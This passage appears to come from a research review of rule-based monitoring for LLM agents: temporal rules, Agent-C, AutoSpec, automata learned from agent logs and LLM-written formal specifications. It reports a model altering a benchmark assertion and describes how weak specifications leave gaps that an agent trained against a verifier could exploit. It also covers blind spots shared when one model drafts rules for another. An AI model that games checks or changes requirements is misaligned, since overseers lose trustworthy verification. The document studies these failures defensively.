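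Labelling errors add up over a session. Suppose a labeller wrongly reports a verification at 1% of steps. If a session has 20 steps before an unverified refund, the chance of at least one such error in those steps is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%, and a single error makes (¬refund) W verify accept the refund. If the labeller wrongly reports a refund at 1% of steps, the monitor raises a false alarm in about 18% of 20-step sessions that contain neither event.

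### Language models as labellers and as judges

Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, tested whether a language model should do the whole check or only label the steps. In their method, TRAC, the model labels each step and an algorithm evaluates the formula. After every step, the algorithm replaces the formula with what the rest of the trace must still satisfy. Roy and Huang's learner does the same when it searches for a distinguishing trace. The refund rule stays unchanged after a greeting, but becomes "true" after a verification and "false" after an unverified refund. If the labels are correct, TRAC never reports a violation that a later event could still repair.

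They compared TRAC with language models that read the log and the rules in English and reported violations themselves. The logs came from agents delivering packages by truck, cooking meals or doing science experiments in three simulated worlds. TRAC scored highest throughout, and even small models used as labellers matched or exceeded the largest models used as judges.

This result indicates that the models labelled single propositions well, because wrong labels are almost the only source of error when the formula is right. Alamdari and colleagues call language models "highly effective" as labellers, but these propositions were easy enough that a short program could also extract them from the state of the simulated world. A model may be less reliable on propositions that need interpretation, such as their example "the agent greeted the customer warmly".

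Giving the judges correct labels for every step did not reliably help, so their main weakness was relating events over time, though they could also misread individual events.

The comparison may still favour TRAC. Alamdari and colleagues supplied correct formulas, which they wrote by hand for two of the three worlds, so no drafting errors could occur. The reference answers also came from TRAC's own algorithm, run with perfect labels. The version in this experiment restarts a rule whenever the trace has satisfied or violated it, so that it can count repeated violations. If *verify* is true only at the moment of the check, this causes an error in the session ⟨greet, verify, refund⟩. The verification satisfies the refund rule, the algorithm restarts the rule, and the refund then counts as a violation. A judge that correctly accepted this session would be marked wrong. Using a proposition that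 stays true after the check avoids the problem.

A second experiment avoids both weaknesses because the models only had to judge whether a complete trace satisfied a rule. The traces were random descriptions such as "a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer", so the models could not guess what usually comes next. The simple rule was F(A ∧ X F B), meaning that A happens and B happens at some later step. Half of the traces satisfied it, so guessing would score 50%.

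Smaller models began to fail when about ten steps separated A from B, and with longer gaps their accuracy fell almost to chance. Frontier models remained accurate on this rule at gaps of up to 1,000 steps, but on rules with a more complex structure their accuracy also declined as the gap grew. Adding more simultaneous rules, up to 20, or describing more objects at each step had similar effects.

The algorithm avoids this difficulty because it never rereads the trace. It stores the remaining formula, which is the same size whether B comes after two steps or a thousand. The models in this experiment had no tools, so the results do not apply to an agent that could write and run its own checking program.

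Alamdari and colleagues also used TRAC to prevent violations. Their monitor samples several possible continuations up to three steps ahead. If a violation looks likely, the monitor reminds the agent of the rule, chooses among several proposed actions or lets a more cautious model act. For every combination of model and simulated world, at least one of these methods reduced violations without a significant loss in task performance.

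### Agent-C enforces rules that people wrote

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which shows how much a system can guarantee when somebody supplies the rules and the system does not learn from logs. Agent-C's language has expressions such as *Before* and *After*. Both can refer to the inputs of tool calls, and *Before* can also refer to the outputs of earlier calls and to the shop's database.

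One rule requires a retail agent to find a user by email before it calls *get_order_details*, and that user must own the order. The ownership condition solves a problem with (¬refund) W verify, which lets the agent refund two customers after verifying only one.

When the agent proposes a tool call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and translates the trace and rules into first-order logic. Z3 then checks whether any continuation could still satisfy the rules. If none could, Agent-C discards the call before it runs and has the model generate another. It can return to an earlier point in the call's text with open-weight models, but must prompt commercial models again.

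Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, which simulates customers of a shop and an airline and includes a written policy for each. With Agent-C, the share of cases in which the model followed the policy rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed within the policy also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5.

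The 100% figure follows almost directly from the design, since Agent-C blocks any call that would break its rules. It does not measure whether the rules match the policy. Kamath and colleagues wrote the rules by hand from the policy documents, and separately report that frontier models can translate English policies into the same rule language.

Rules written by hand can also differ from the policy they are meant to enforce. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. But the printed rule accepts any payment method whose identifier contains the text "gift_card". Unless the refund tool makes its own check, the agent could send the refund to somebody else's gift card without violating the rule.

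### What past success cannot establish

A log of successful runs shows that a certain order of events was sufficient, but not that it was necessary. LogicGuard has better evidence when the environment returns an error. If the game blocks an agent from mining a diamond with a stone pickaxe, for example, the critic has a record of a failed attempt. But the shop's refund tool might pay an unverified customer without returning an error. The customer would be satisfied, so selecting sessions by task success would keep this one as a good example.

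Efficiency is a poor guide for the same reason. An identity check exists to stop impostors, but the log may not contain any. If every customer in the log passes, the check never changes the outcome, and a critic that looks for wasted actions could reasonably classify it as redundant and propose a rule against it.

A sequence's rarity is equally weak evidence that it is forbidden. Suppose a legitimate sequence, such as a manager's approval before a large refund, occurs in one session out of 500. The chance that 1,000 recorded sessions contain no example is (1 − 1/500)^1000, or about 14%. In that case, TraceAegis would flag the first approved large refund as an anomaly, just as it would flag an attack.

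To learn which orders are required or forbidden, the shop needs a written policy or people who label individual sessions as safe or unsafe.

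## Refining agent rules with a symbolic learner: AutoSpec

Many agents ask for confirmation before a borderline action, and each approval or rejection is a judgement about safety. In *AUTOSPEC*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind SpecGen, use these judgements to improve rules written by experts. A symbolic learner refines the rules without a language model, so the result is a short logical condition that a person can read.

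AutoSpec's rules concern single events. The other two systems in this section infer automata, which describe the order of events but are not temporal formulas.

### How AutoSpec edits a rule

AutoSpec refines the conditions of AgentSpec rules but not their triggers. It builds each condition from predicates, which are yes-or-no tests on a single event. Each kind of agent has a fixed library of 16 to 24 predicates. If any rule fires on any event, AutoSpec classifies the whole trace as unsafe.

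AutoSpec uses a form of counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, in which one component proposes a program and another checks it against a specification. Each failed check yields a counterexample that the next proposal must handle. AutoSpec checks rules against labelled traces instead of a specification, so a rule that passes may still be wrong about other traces.

Each round has four steps:

1. AutoSpec runs the current rules on the labelled traces and collects the false alarms and the missed unsafe traces.
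2. A learner called ILASP searches for the smallest combination of predicates that is true of every missed unsafe trace and of no false alarm.
3. AutoSpec turns the predicates into edits. It can add a condition to a rule, add an exception, drop a condition, or add a new rule beside the old ones.
4. It scores every edited rule set on the labelled traces and keeps the best one if it beats the current rules. Otherwise it stops.

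The main score is F1, which combines alarm precision P and alarm recall R as 2PR/(P + R) and is high only when both are high.

ILASP performs inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from examples. Given background facts B, the learner looks for a hypothesis H such that B and H together imply every positive example and no negative one. Here the background facts record which predicates are true of each event. As with minimal temporal formulas, the smallest hypothesis that fits the examples may not be the intended one.

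A symbolic learner suits this task because labelled traces are scarce. In *Using ILP to Learn AppArmor Policies*, Brodschelm and Gelderie chose inductive logic programming for access-control rules, arguing that typical modern machine learning needs many examples and gives no guarantees. In *Safety Properties of Inductive Logic Programming*, Leech, Schoots and Skalse (2020) list convenient specification among the advantages of inductive logic programming over neural networks.

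The learner also keeps the search manageable. A condition can require, exclude or ignore each predicate, so 20 predicates allow 3^20 possible conditions, or about 3.5 billion. AutoSpec scored only 319 candidate edits for one agent and 600 for the other, and each refinement took less than half a minute on a laptop.

### Two rounds on a network rule

Ma and colleagues illustrate the loop with a rule that flags every network call a script makes. Their example uses 10 unsafe and 15 safe traces.

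In the first round, the false alarms include nine harmless scripts that use a package manager, a program that downloads and installs software. The learner finds that the predicate *is_pkg_mgr* distinguishes them from the unsafe scripts, and AutoSpec adds it as an exception:

net_call ∧ ¬is_pkg_mgr

This raises alarm precision to 0.75. One unsafe script still gets through. It sends credentials to an outside server, but it reaches the network by starting a separate program, so *net_call* is false. In the second round, the learner finds that this script reads credentials and contacts an outside host, while the false alarms do neither. AutoSpec adds a second branch:

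(net_call ∧ ¬is_pkg_mgr) ∨ (rd_cred ∧ ext_host)

The loop then stops, although some errors remain. After the first round, the rule flags nine of the ten unsafe traces with a precision of 0.75, so it also raises three false alarms (9/12 = 0.75). A new branch can only add alarms, so those three remain and precision after the second round is at most 10/13, or about 0.77.

The exception may also be too broad, because its first branch would allow a script that uses a package manager to install a malicious package. AutoSpec could correct this only after someone labelled such a script unsafe. Labels that come from user approvals can also be wrong. If a hurried user approves a dangerous call, the trace counts as safe, and AutoSpec searches for an exception that permits the call.

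### Why the rules cannot express order

All the predicates in a branch must be true of the same event. The network example conflicts with this requirement, because Ma and colleagues write that *rd_cred* and *ext_host* hold "at different steps" of the missed trace. If so, the new branch never fires on the trace that prompted it.

Reading credentials and contacting an outside service are each routine, but doing the first and then the second may be theft. The temporal formula G(rd_cred → G ¬ext_host) would forbid any contact with an outside host once the agent has read credentials. It would also block many legitimate logins, so a real rule would need an exception for approved hosts.

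The limitation matters less for the code agent, whose traces average only 1.4 events because a single script can read a file and send it somewhere. In the shop, verification and refund are separate tool calls, so the refund rule would again need a predicate that someone has programmed to stay true after a successful check, as in LogicGuard.

AutoSpec can only choose from the predicates already in its library. Suppose the shop's library has tests for a refund, a large amount and a verified customer, but none for a manager's approval. An approved refund of 800 euros and an unapproved one look identical to AutoSpec, so no edit can flag one without the other. Ma and colleagues point out that such unresolved cases show where the library needs a new predicate. A language model might help write it, but they did not test this.

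They also suggest adding temporal operators, since the loop does not depend on which language the rules are written in. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) already combines predicates and temporal operators into requirements on an agent's whole trajectory. Its checker can both block proposed actions and evaluate recorded runs, without calling a language model.

### Data and reported results

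The experiments used 191 traces from an agent that runs Python code, 91 of them unsafe, and 100 traces from a simulated household robot, 52 of them unsafe. The unsafe code-agent traces came from the benchmark that AgentSpec and AIR used, with up to four from each of its 25 kinds of risk. The robot traces averaged 5.1 events. People labelled each trace as a whole and did not mark the event at fault.

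| Method | Code: missed | Code: false alarms | Code: F1 | Household: missed | Household: false alarms | Household: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rules | 1 | 31 | 0.698 | 35 | 0 | 0.493 |
| Language model as classifier | 12 | 0 | 0.813 | 4 | 9 | 0.881 |
| AutoSpec without the logic learner | 26 | 0 | 0.480 | 26 | 0 | 0.667 |
| AutoSpec | 0 | 2 | 0.980 | 3 | 4 | 0.933 |

The experts' rules for code flagged many harmless scripts, and their rules for the robot missed two thirds of the unsafe runs. AutoSpec largely corrected both problems. Random edits to the rules barely changed the scores, so the improvement does not come merely from trying many changes.

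The language model in the table classified traces directly, given five safe and five unsafe traces as examples, and did not write any rules. The comparison therefore does not test whether a language model could revise the rules as well as the logic learner did. Testing that would require giving the model the same labelled traces, existing rules and predicate library, asking it for edited rules, and scoring those rules on new traces.

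The two approaches could also work together. For example, OpenAI o1's ban on all pouring would produce a false alarm whenever the robot watered a plant. AutoSpec could use those alarms to add an exception to the rule, if its library had a suitable predicate. Ma and colleagues started only from expert rules and, in one test, a deliberately weak rule.

The safe traces for code may have made the task easier. GPT-5.1-Codex generated them from prompts that asked for harmless operations resembling the unsafe ones but avoiding the security predicates, and AutoSpec's rules consist of those predicates. The model did not always avoid them, as the experts' 31 false alarms show. The household labels also overlap with the predicates. Annotators marked a run unsafe if, for example, the robot approached a danger zone without precautions or carried liquid near electronics, and the library has predicates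 for danger zones and for carrying liquids. A real deployment would include harms that nobody had anticipated in the library.

### Signs that the main scores are not from new traces

Ma and colleagues describe the scores in the table as results on traces held back from refinement, but the household robot scores are inconsistent with this. The expert rules missed 35 unsafe traces and had a recall of 0.327, which fits 17 detections out of 52. The other household rows also fit a total of 52 unsafe traces, which is the number in the entire dataset.

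For code, the other methods' scores fit 38 unsafe traces, which could be a held-out part of the 91. With 38 correct alarms and 2 false ones, AutoSpec would have a precision of 38/40, or 0.950, and an F1 of 0.974. The paper instead reports 0.960 and 0.980, which would fit 48 unsafe traces. The difference is small, but it suggests that AutoSpec was scored on a different set of traces from the other methods.

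AutoSpec's F1 scores of 0.980 and 0.933 are identical to those the paper reports elsewhere for the traces used in refinement, so they most likely measure how well the rules fit their training data. That would inflate the scores, because AutoSpec picks the best of several hundred candidates by their score on those traces.

The claimed 4.8-fold advantage from the logic learner also calls for caution. It comes from F1 scores on code of 0.980 with the learner and 0.203 without it, in a test where both versions started from a rule that never fired. When the version without the learner started from the expert rules, it reached 0.480. The learner still helped considerably, but by a factor of about two.

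### The transfer test and the user study

A separate experiment gives a better estimate of performance on new traces. Ma and colleagues refined the rules on a random 70% of each dataset and tested them on the other 30%. F1 on the new traces was 0.957 for code and 0.842 for the household robot.

The household score is lower than the language model classifier's 0.881 in the main table. The two scores come from different sets of traces, so they do not show that the classifier is better, but they do make AutoSpec's apparent lead on household tasks uncertain. AutoSpec still leads on code.

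The test had only 30 household traces, so the reported precision of 0.800 and recall of 0.889 fit just two sets of counts. Either 18 traces were unsafe and the rules wrongly flagged 4 of the 12 safe ones, or 9 were unsafe and the rules wrongly flagged 2 of the 21 safe ones. The dataset's balance makes the first more plausible. Even at the lower false-alarm rate of 2 in 21, only about one alarm in 100 would be genuine if one in a thousand of a robot's runs were unsafe.

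A random split also makes the test fairly easy for code. When a kind of risk has four traces, the split usually puts some on each side, and the AIR study found that cases of one kind are very similar. Withholding whole kinds of risk from training would show whether the rules work on unfamiliar hazards.

Ten practitioners then compared AutoSpec's rules with the classifier's explanations in four scenarios. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the rules 4.97 for ease of understanding and the explanations 3.45. The gap was larger for ease of modification (4.83 versus 2.73). One participant worried that changing a prompt might accidentally unblock dangerous calls, whereas editing a rule has a precise, local effect.

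The practitioners saw the correct label for every trace, so the study did not test whether they could notice a wrong rule. It also left out the expert rules that AutoSpec started from, which are just as symbolic and might have scored equally well.

### Automata that describe an agent's habits

AutoSpec ignores order, but other symbolic learners recover it from agent logs. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) builds automata for 12 public datasets of agents that write code, browse the web or serve customers. A program first reduces each message to an activity, such as the name of the tool called. It arranges the traces in a tree in which runs with the same beginning share a path, then merges all states that follow the same activity. Finally, it drops most transitions that occurred only once.

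The resulting automaton's state depends only on the last activity, so it has one state per activity plus a starting state, which gave 7 to 43 states in these datasets. Cho and colleagues compared this method with two older ones that also merge states. K-tails merges states that can be followed by the same sequences of up to k events, and Alergia merges states whose continuations have statistically similar frequencies. The table shows the number of states for four of the datasets.

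| Agent | Last activity | Alergia | K-tails, k = 1 | K-tails, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (SWE-agent) | 25 | 35 | 75 | 333 |
| Web browsing (WebArena) | 25 | 149 | 25 | 164 |
| Shop (τ²-bench) | 19 | 25 | 47 | 875 |
| Telecom support (τ²-bench) | 43 | 75 | 211 | timed out |

Cho and colleagues treat the small size as an advantage because it leaves more observations per state for estimating what happens there. On new traces, their automata followed at least 99.7% of each run on average. They also rejected nearly all traces whose events had been shuffled.

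But a rule such as the refund rule can need the extra states. Suppose the shop's log contains many copies of two sessions, ⟨greet, answer, close⟩ and ⟨greet, verify, answer, refund⟩. The last-activity method merges the two states that follow *answer*. The automaton then accepts ⟨greet, answer, refund⟩, a session that never occurred in the log and gives a refund without verification. K-tails with k = 1 keeps the two states separate because one leads to *close* and the other to *refund*, so its automaton rejects that session.

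Tests by Cho and colleagues suggest this weakness. When they deleted one activity from a trace, the automaton rejected the altered trace in 80% of cases for the shop, 77% for an airline and 61% for telecom support. A skipped identity check would also appear in a log as a missing activity. Some deletions were probably harmless, so the share of accepted traces is not the rate of missed violations. Still, an automaton that accepts one in five shortened shop sessions is a weak safeguard against skipped steps.

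### Typical, successful and permitted runs

Cho and colleagues learned these automata from both failed and successful runs, so the automata describe both. How far an automaton could follow a run predicted failure no better than chance. In the customer-service datasets, automata built separately from failed and successful runs had the same structure and differed only in how often each transition occurred.

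Prediction improved when a classifier received labelled outcomes and details about each state, such as how often the agent visited it and how many errors occurred there. For telecom support, it gave a failed run a higher risk score than a successful one in 94% of pairs. These scores can help an operator decide which runs to inspect, but a high score does not identify a forbidden action.

A simpler monitor for the coding agent reached an F1 of 0.904 after seeing about a third of each run. Because 84% of the runs failed, flagging every run would have scored 0.914. The monitor's features separated failed runs from successful ones moderately better than chance, by a measure that does not depend on the failure rate.

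*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to simplify an agent's logs, a task that the other automaton learner leaves to handwritten programs. The agent tests security by trying to gain administrator access to deliberately vulnerable computers. Its logs contain shell commands and free text, which are too varied for an automaton learner. The language model first proposes categories for the agent's actions and the computer's responses, then merges categories that mean the same thing and assigns every step to one of them. The Alergia algorithm then learns a Markov chain, an automaton with a probability on each transition, from 20 simplified runs per computer.

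In one case, the chain showed that the agent usually found a misconfigured permission but exploited it immediately only 30% of the time. Otherwise it kept exploring before it succeeded. The chains also helped guide weaker models. Across 60 attempts on 12 computers, a model with 14 billion parameters succeeded once without help and 23 times when a chain suggested each next step.

Much like TRAC, ATLAS uses a language model to label events by category and an algorithm to handle their order. But Lopez-Miguel and colleagues did not measure how accurately the model assigned the categories. If it put quoting a refund and paying one into the same category, no automaton learned afterwards could distinguish them.

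ATLAS also shows why a description cannot simply become a rule. A monitor that enforced the most successful paths in the ATLAS chains would require the agent to break into computers. Breaking in is the purpose of an authorised security test but a serious offence without authorisation, and the traces would be the same in both cases.

Someone must therefore decide which transitions are permitted, which are forbidden and which are merely common. The automaton for the coding agent has about 50 transitions, few enough to review by hand, but some may be acceptable only in certain circumstances. In the shop's last-activity automaton, the arrow from *answer* to *refund* is correct only for verified customers. Deleting it would block them along with everyone else. The reviewer would first have to split the state by whether the customer has been verified, which amounts to writing the refund rule by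 hand.

A usable rule also needs a response to violations, such as blocking the call or asking a manager, and a log of ordinary runs does not supply one. AutoSpec avoids much of this work because its expert rules already specify the response and its labels identify the unsafe runs. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues mention runtime monitoring only as future work.

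## Specifications that follow faulty code instead of the requirement

An automaton mined from an agent's log describes how the agent behaves, including its mistakes. A language model that also has the written requirement could do better by following the requirement wherever the log conflicts with it. Suppose the shop's policy requires verification before a refund, but in the log the agent always issues the refund first and verifies afterwards. The model should write a rule that these sessions violate. If it writes a rule that they satisfy, the monitor will never report the agent's mistake.

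The closest experiments concern program contracts and theorem statements, not temporal formulas. The main one uses a program's source code, instead of a log, as the record of its behaviour.

### Contracts for faulty programs

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave language models programming-contest problems, each with a C program that a person had written to solve it. Of the 1,403 programs, 500 were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. The models had to write a contract for each program in ACSL, an annotation language for C, without being told whether the program was correct. The verifier Frama-C then tried to prove that the program satisfied the contract.

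A contract that matches the requirement should pass for a correct program and fail for a faulty one. But a contract can also fail because it is wrong or too hard to prove in the 30 seconds allowed, so Wang and colleagues ran each faulty program on up to 40 contest tests while a tool checked the contract. They counted a contract that failed for a faulty program as consistent with the requirement if it flagged more than 40% of the runs that gave wrong answers.

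These are the results for the 903 faulty programs:

| Contract | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid syntax | 413 | 176 | 390 |
| Rejects the program, consistent with the requirement | 222 (24.6%) | 235 (26.0%) | 219 (24.3%) |
| Rejects the program, inconsistent with the requirement | 103 | 156 | 109 |
| Rejects the program, inconclusive on the tests | 82 | 303 | 116 |
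| Accepts the program, misled by the code | 48 | 27 | 36 |
| Accepts the program, too weak | 35 | 6 | 33 |

Only about a quarter of the faulty programs received a contract that was both valid and consistent with the requirement. GPT-5.5 made far fewer syntax errors than the other models but produced hardly any more contracts that were consistent. Some of its 303 inconclusive contracts may be right, because they often used auxiliary definitions that were too complex for the tests. However, the consistency criterion does not require a contract to accept correct answers, so a contract that rejected every run would count as consistent. The models ran with thinking mode off, which may have lowered all three scores.

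### Too weak or misled

In one benchmark problem, a program must return the number of cells in a rhombus of order *n*, which is 2n(n − 1) + 1. Suppose a faulty program returns 2n(n + 1) + 1. The contract "the result is at least 1" is too weak because both this program and a correct one satisfy it. The contract "the result is 2n(n + 1) + 1" is misled because it turns the error into a requirement, so it would reject the program if a programmer later fixed the error.

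Misled contracts outnumbered weak ones for all three models, but the criteria separate the two poorly. Wang and colleagues classify an accepting contract as misled if it stops more than 40% of the failing runs or more than 10% of the successful ones. But once Frama-C has proved that a program satisfies its contract, a run should violate the contract only if the precondition excludes the input. The misled contract in the rhombus example would not stop any runs of the faulty program, so it would not count as misled. People who judged 50 contracts per model agreed moderately well with the automatic labels overall, but the total number of accepting contracts is still more reliable than the division into misled and weak.

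### What the verifier's approval is worth

Frama-C accepted the contract for only 4% to 9% of the faulty programs, depending on the model, but with the same inputs it accepted the contract for only 15% to 25% of the correct ones. If half of all programs were faulty, faulty programs would make up 39% of those that passed with GPT-5.4-mini's contracts, 33% with DeepSeek's and 13% with GPT-5.5's.

Wang and colleagues also divided the programs into four complexity classes. This table pools the three models and shows how often Frama-C accepted a program with its contract:

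| Class | Correct programs accepted | Faulty programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| CF-1, no branches | 60% | 28% |
| CF-2, branches but no loops | 54% | 18% |
| CF-3, single-level loops | 13% | 4% |
| CF-4, nested loops | 1% | 0.5% |

To prove anything about a loop, Frama-C needs a loop invariant, a condition that holds on every pass, and the models rarely supplied enough invariants for a proof. The low figures for faulty programs with loops are therefore not evidence that the contracts were better. Approval of faulty code was most common among the simplest programs, where Frama-C can complete more proofs.

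Copying the code also makes a proof easier. For correct programs, Frama-C accepted 22.7% of contracts when the models saw only the code, 18.5% when they also saw the requirement, and 9.3% when they saw the requirement and only the function's signature. Given only the code of a correct rhombus program, GPT-5.5 copied its formula, and the proof succeeded immediately. When it also had the requirement, which defines each rhombus from the previous one, it wrote the contract that way, and Frama-C could not prove that this definition agrees with the code's formula. A developer who picks the prompt with the highest share of accepted contracts would therefore favour the one that encourages copying.

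In a method called RULER, the model first derives the expected behaviour from the requirement alone, then is given the code and revises its contract using feedback from Frama-C. A language model controls when revision stops, which can happen even though the proof has failed. Across the three models, RULER raised the share of consistent contracts for faulty programs only slightly, from 25.0% to 29.5%. GPT-5.5 did best after one round of revision and then got worse, perhaps because further feedback made its contracts follow the faulty code more closely.

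HoarePrompt, which doesn't use formal contracts, was much better at detecting faulty programs. It describes the program's state in English at each step and asks a language model whether the program meets the requirement. With GPT-5.5, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct programs and its accuracy on faulty ones) was 91%. Wang and colleagues report at most 31% for contracts, which is worse than guessing, but they appear to count many of Frama-C's rejections of faulty programs as errors. If programs are classified only by whether Frama-C accepts them, the figures for the full benchmark give contracts with GPT-5.5 a balanced accuracy of about 61%.

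### From faulty programs to a misbehaving agent

Temporal rules can have both kinds of error. If the shop's agent always refunds before verifying, the log contains many sessions like ⟨greet, refund, verify⟩. The "eventually" draft, G(refund → F verify), accepts these sessions and rejects the correct order, as a misled contract would. The formula F refund → F verify is only weak, because it accepts both orders.

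The one-quarter figure should not carry over to agent logs. Many contracts failed because of invalid ACSL or difficult proofs, while a monitor can check a temporal rule on a session without proving anything. The drafter also needs less from a log than from code, because a contract has to deal with memory and loops, while a rule about refunds needs little more than the event names.

The tendency to follow observed behaviour probably carries over, and it could be stronger. A returns policy leaves open details that a contest problem would define precisely, and a drafter may fill them in from the log. Some systems also reward agreement with the log. Janaka, for example, modifies a formula to raise its score on the traces, and TraceAegis tells its model to keep conditions found in most runs.

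The drafted rule would depend largely on how often the agent misbehaves. An error in a program's code stays there permanently, but a drafter could treat a rare violation in a log as an exception, as an automaton miner prunes rare paths. If the agent skips verification every time, only the policy can reveal the problem. The experiments with LogicGuard and TraceAegis did not include a policy that contradicted the log. A direct test would give a model the same policy with several logs, each with a different share of sessions that violate it, and record when the drafted rule changes.

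Classical miners have the same weakness because they also describe observed behaviour. Wang and colleagues note that a specification inferred from faulty code alone will encode the faulty behaviour. On the shop's log, Texada would report that a refund precedes every verification, with no counterexamples. Texada does not take the policy as input, so its user has no reason to think the rule came from the policy. A language model's draft is more likely to mislead a reviewer, who may assume that it follows the policy because the model was given the policy.

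The shop can reduce this risk by drafting the rule from the policy and a list of event names before checking it against the log. A person can then review the sessions that violate the draft.

### An altered assertion in LiveFMBench

A model can also change a formal requirement that it should have left alone. For *LiveFMBench*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave models C programs containing an assertion, a condition that must hold at one point in the program, and had them add the annotations that Frama-C needs to prove the assertion.

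In one program, the assertion required every element of an array to be zero. The model replaced it with an assertion that element *i* is 1 if i >> 16 is greater than 250, and 0 otherwise. Since i >> 16 is *i* divided by 65,536 and rounded down, the new assertion allows a 1 only from position 16,449,536 onwards. The array has fewer than 100,000 elements, so the two assertions are equivalent in this program, but they would differ if the array were large enough. The new expression probably comes from the loop that fills the array. If so, this specification also follows the code.

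Depending on the model and dataset, between 9% and 73% of the outputs changed the program or its assertions. Some changes were harmless, such as turning a variable into a named constant. Excluding all altered outputs lowered the measured success rate by about a fifth. Xu and colleagues could detect the changes automatically because they had the original assertion in formal notation. When the requirement exists only in English, there is no formal version for an automatic check to compare with the draft.

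### Specifications that accept wrong outputs

Weak specifications also occur when the model has no faulty program to copy. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to read the English text of 581 contest problems and write preconditions and postconditions for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. The tests include invalid inputs and wrong outputs, collected mainly from contests in which participants design inputs to break one another's programs.

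For example, a task may ask for the first position of a number in a sorted list. If the postcondition only requires the number to be at the returned position, it also accepts later positions when the number repeats. Testing the postcondition against correct answers cannot reveal this error, because the first position also satisfies it.

| Model | Accepts all valid inputs and correct outputs | Also rejects all invalid inputs and wrong outputs |
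|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |

Of the GPT-5.3-Codex specifications that accepted everything they should, about a quarter also accepted something they should not. A model trained to pass the verifier could learn to exploit such gaps. Difficulty with the underlying problems explains few of the errors. Agarwal and colleagues examined 187 problems that had a single correct answer for each input and for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification. The same model solved 153 of them in Python.

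Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, used their evaluation method, COINS, and found no such gaps. Six models wrote specifications for 164 short programming problems in Rocq, a system for checking formal proofs. For each test case, Gemini 3 Pro Preview tried to prove that the specification accepts the given output. Across the six models, 107 specifications passed all the tests with correct outputs, and Gemini did not prove that any of them accepted a wrong output.

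This result is weaker evidence than it seems. When Gemini judged that a specification rejected an output, it did not attempt a proof, and a failed proof attempt does not establish rejection either. COINS used only ten wrong outputs per problem, while Verus-SpecGym uses an average of 55 and can usually run a specification to get a definite answer. The models in COINS also received a correct program along with the description, so the code could not mislead them. Misu and colleagues had used Spec-Harness to find many permissive contracts for correct Java methods.

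### Checking a specification by translating it back

Tests like these require known wrong outputs, which a team with a new requirement may not have. A simpler check is to ask a language model whether the specification matches the requirement. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own specifications this way, it approved 49 of 191 that Agarwal and colleagues' tests had shown to be wrong.

Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue in *claimcheck* that a model that has just read the requirement tends to read it into the specification. Their tool therefore uses two models. The first translates the specification into English without seeing the requirement. The second compares this translation with the requirement without seeing the specification.

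For example, one requirement is to remove the front element of an array, but the contract defines the result as the array from position 0 up to, but not including, the last position. The first model describes this as all elements except the last, and the second reports that the contract removes an element from the wrong end.

The benchmark has 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal texts, of which 1,380 do not match. The formal texts are contracts in Dafny, a language with built-in verification, and theorem statements in Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. In 1,029 of the matching pairs, the formal text has been rewritten but keeps its meaning, so a model cannot score well just by detecting edits.

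The next table compares claimcheck with a single model that receives both texts and the same guidance on harmless rewrites and typical errors. Some figures are calculated from the reported averages.

| Formal language | Mismatches detected, single model | Mismatches detected, claimcheck | False alarms, single model | False alarms, claimcheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 92% | 95% | 14% | 8% |
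| Lean | 96% | 88% | 30% | 13% |
| Rocq | over 99% | 98% | 34% | 22% |

claimcheck's main advantage is fewer false alarms. On Lean, it missed about three times as many mismatches as the single model. At the Dafny rates, if ten of 100 contracts were wrong, claimcheck would flag about nine of them and seven or eight of the correct ones.

When Amster and colleagues showed the translator the requirement instead of hiding it, the share of mismatches detected fell by 6 to 9 percentage points. The advantage of using two steps also depends on the judge. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, a version of claimcheck whose judge also sees the formal text did about as well as a single call with the same advice.

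The benchmark's mismatches are deliberate edits, and many are easy to spot. In Isabelle, 92% of them simply negate the theorem. Errors that models make themselves may be harder to detect. Amster and colleagues cite *Mathesis*, an earlier study of Lean statements written by models, in which back-translation reached an F1 of 0.65 and direct comparison reached 0.85.

The benchmark contains no temporal formulas, but the shop could apply the method to its three drafts. A good translation of the until draft would be "no refund comes before a verification, and every session includes a verification". The second condition is not in the policy, so the comparison should expose it. A looser translation, "the agent verifies the customer before a refund", would hide the error. The translator also needs the definition of each proposition. If *verify* is true even when the customer fails the check, a translation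 based on the name alone would describe the customer's identity as verified, and the comparison would not reveal the mistake.

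## Risks when one model writes the rules for another

Suppose the shop asks a language model to draft rules for its customer-service agent, and the agent runs on the same model or a similar one. The drafter might overlook exactly the hazards that the agent falls into. This concern has three premises:

1. Drafted rules have gaps.
2. Review misses some of the gaps.
3. The agent's violations fall into the remaining gaps more often than chance would predict.

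The first premise has good evidence. For example, OpenAI o1 missed engineers' rules in both of Kholkar and Ahuja's projects. Only the third premise is specific to models that constrain other models, and the evidence for it is mostly indirect.

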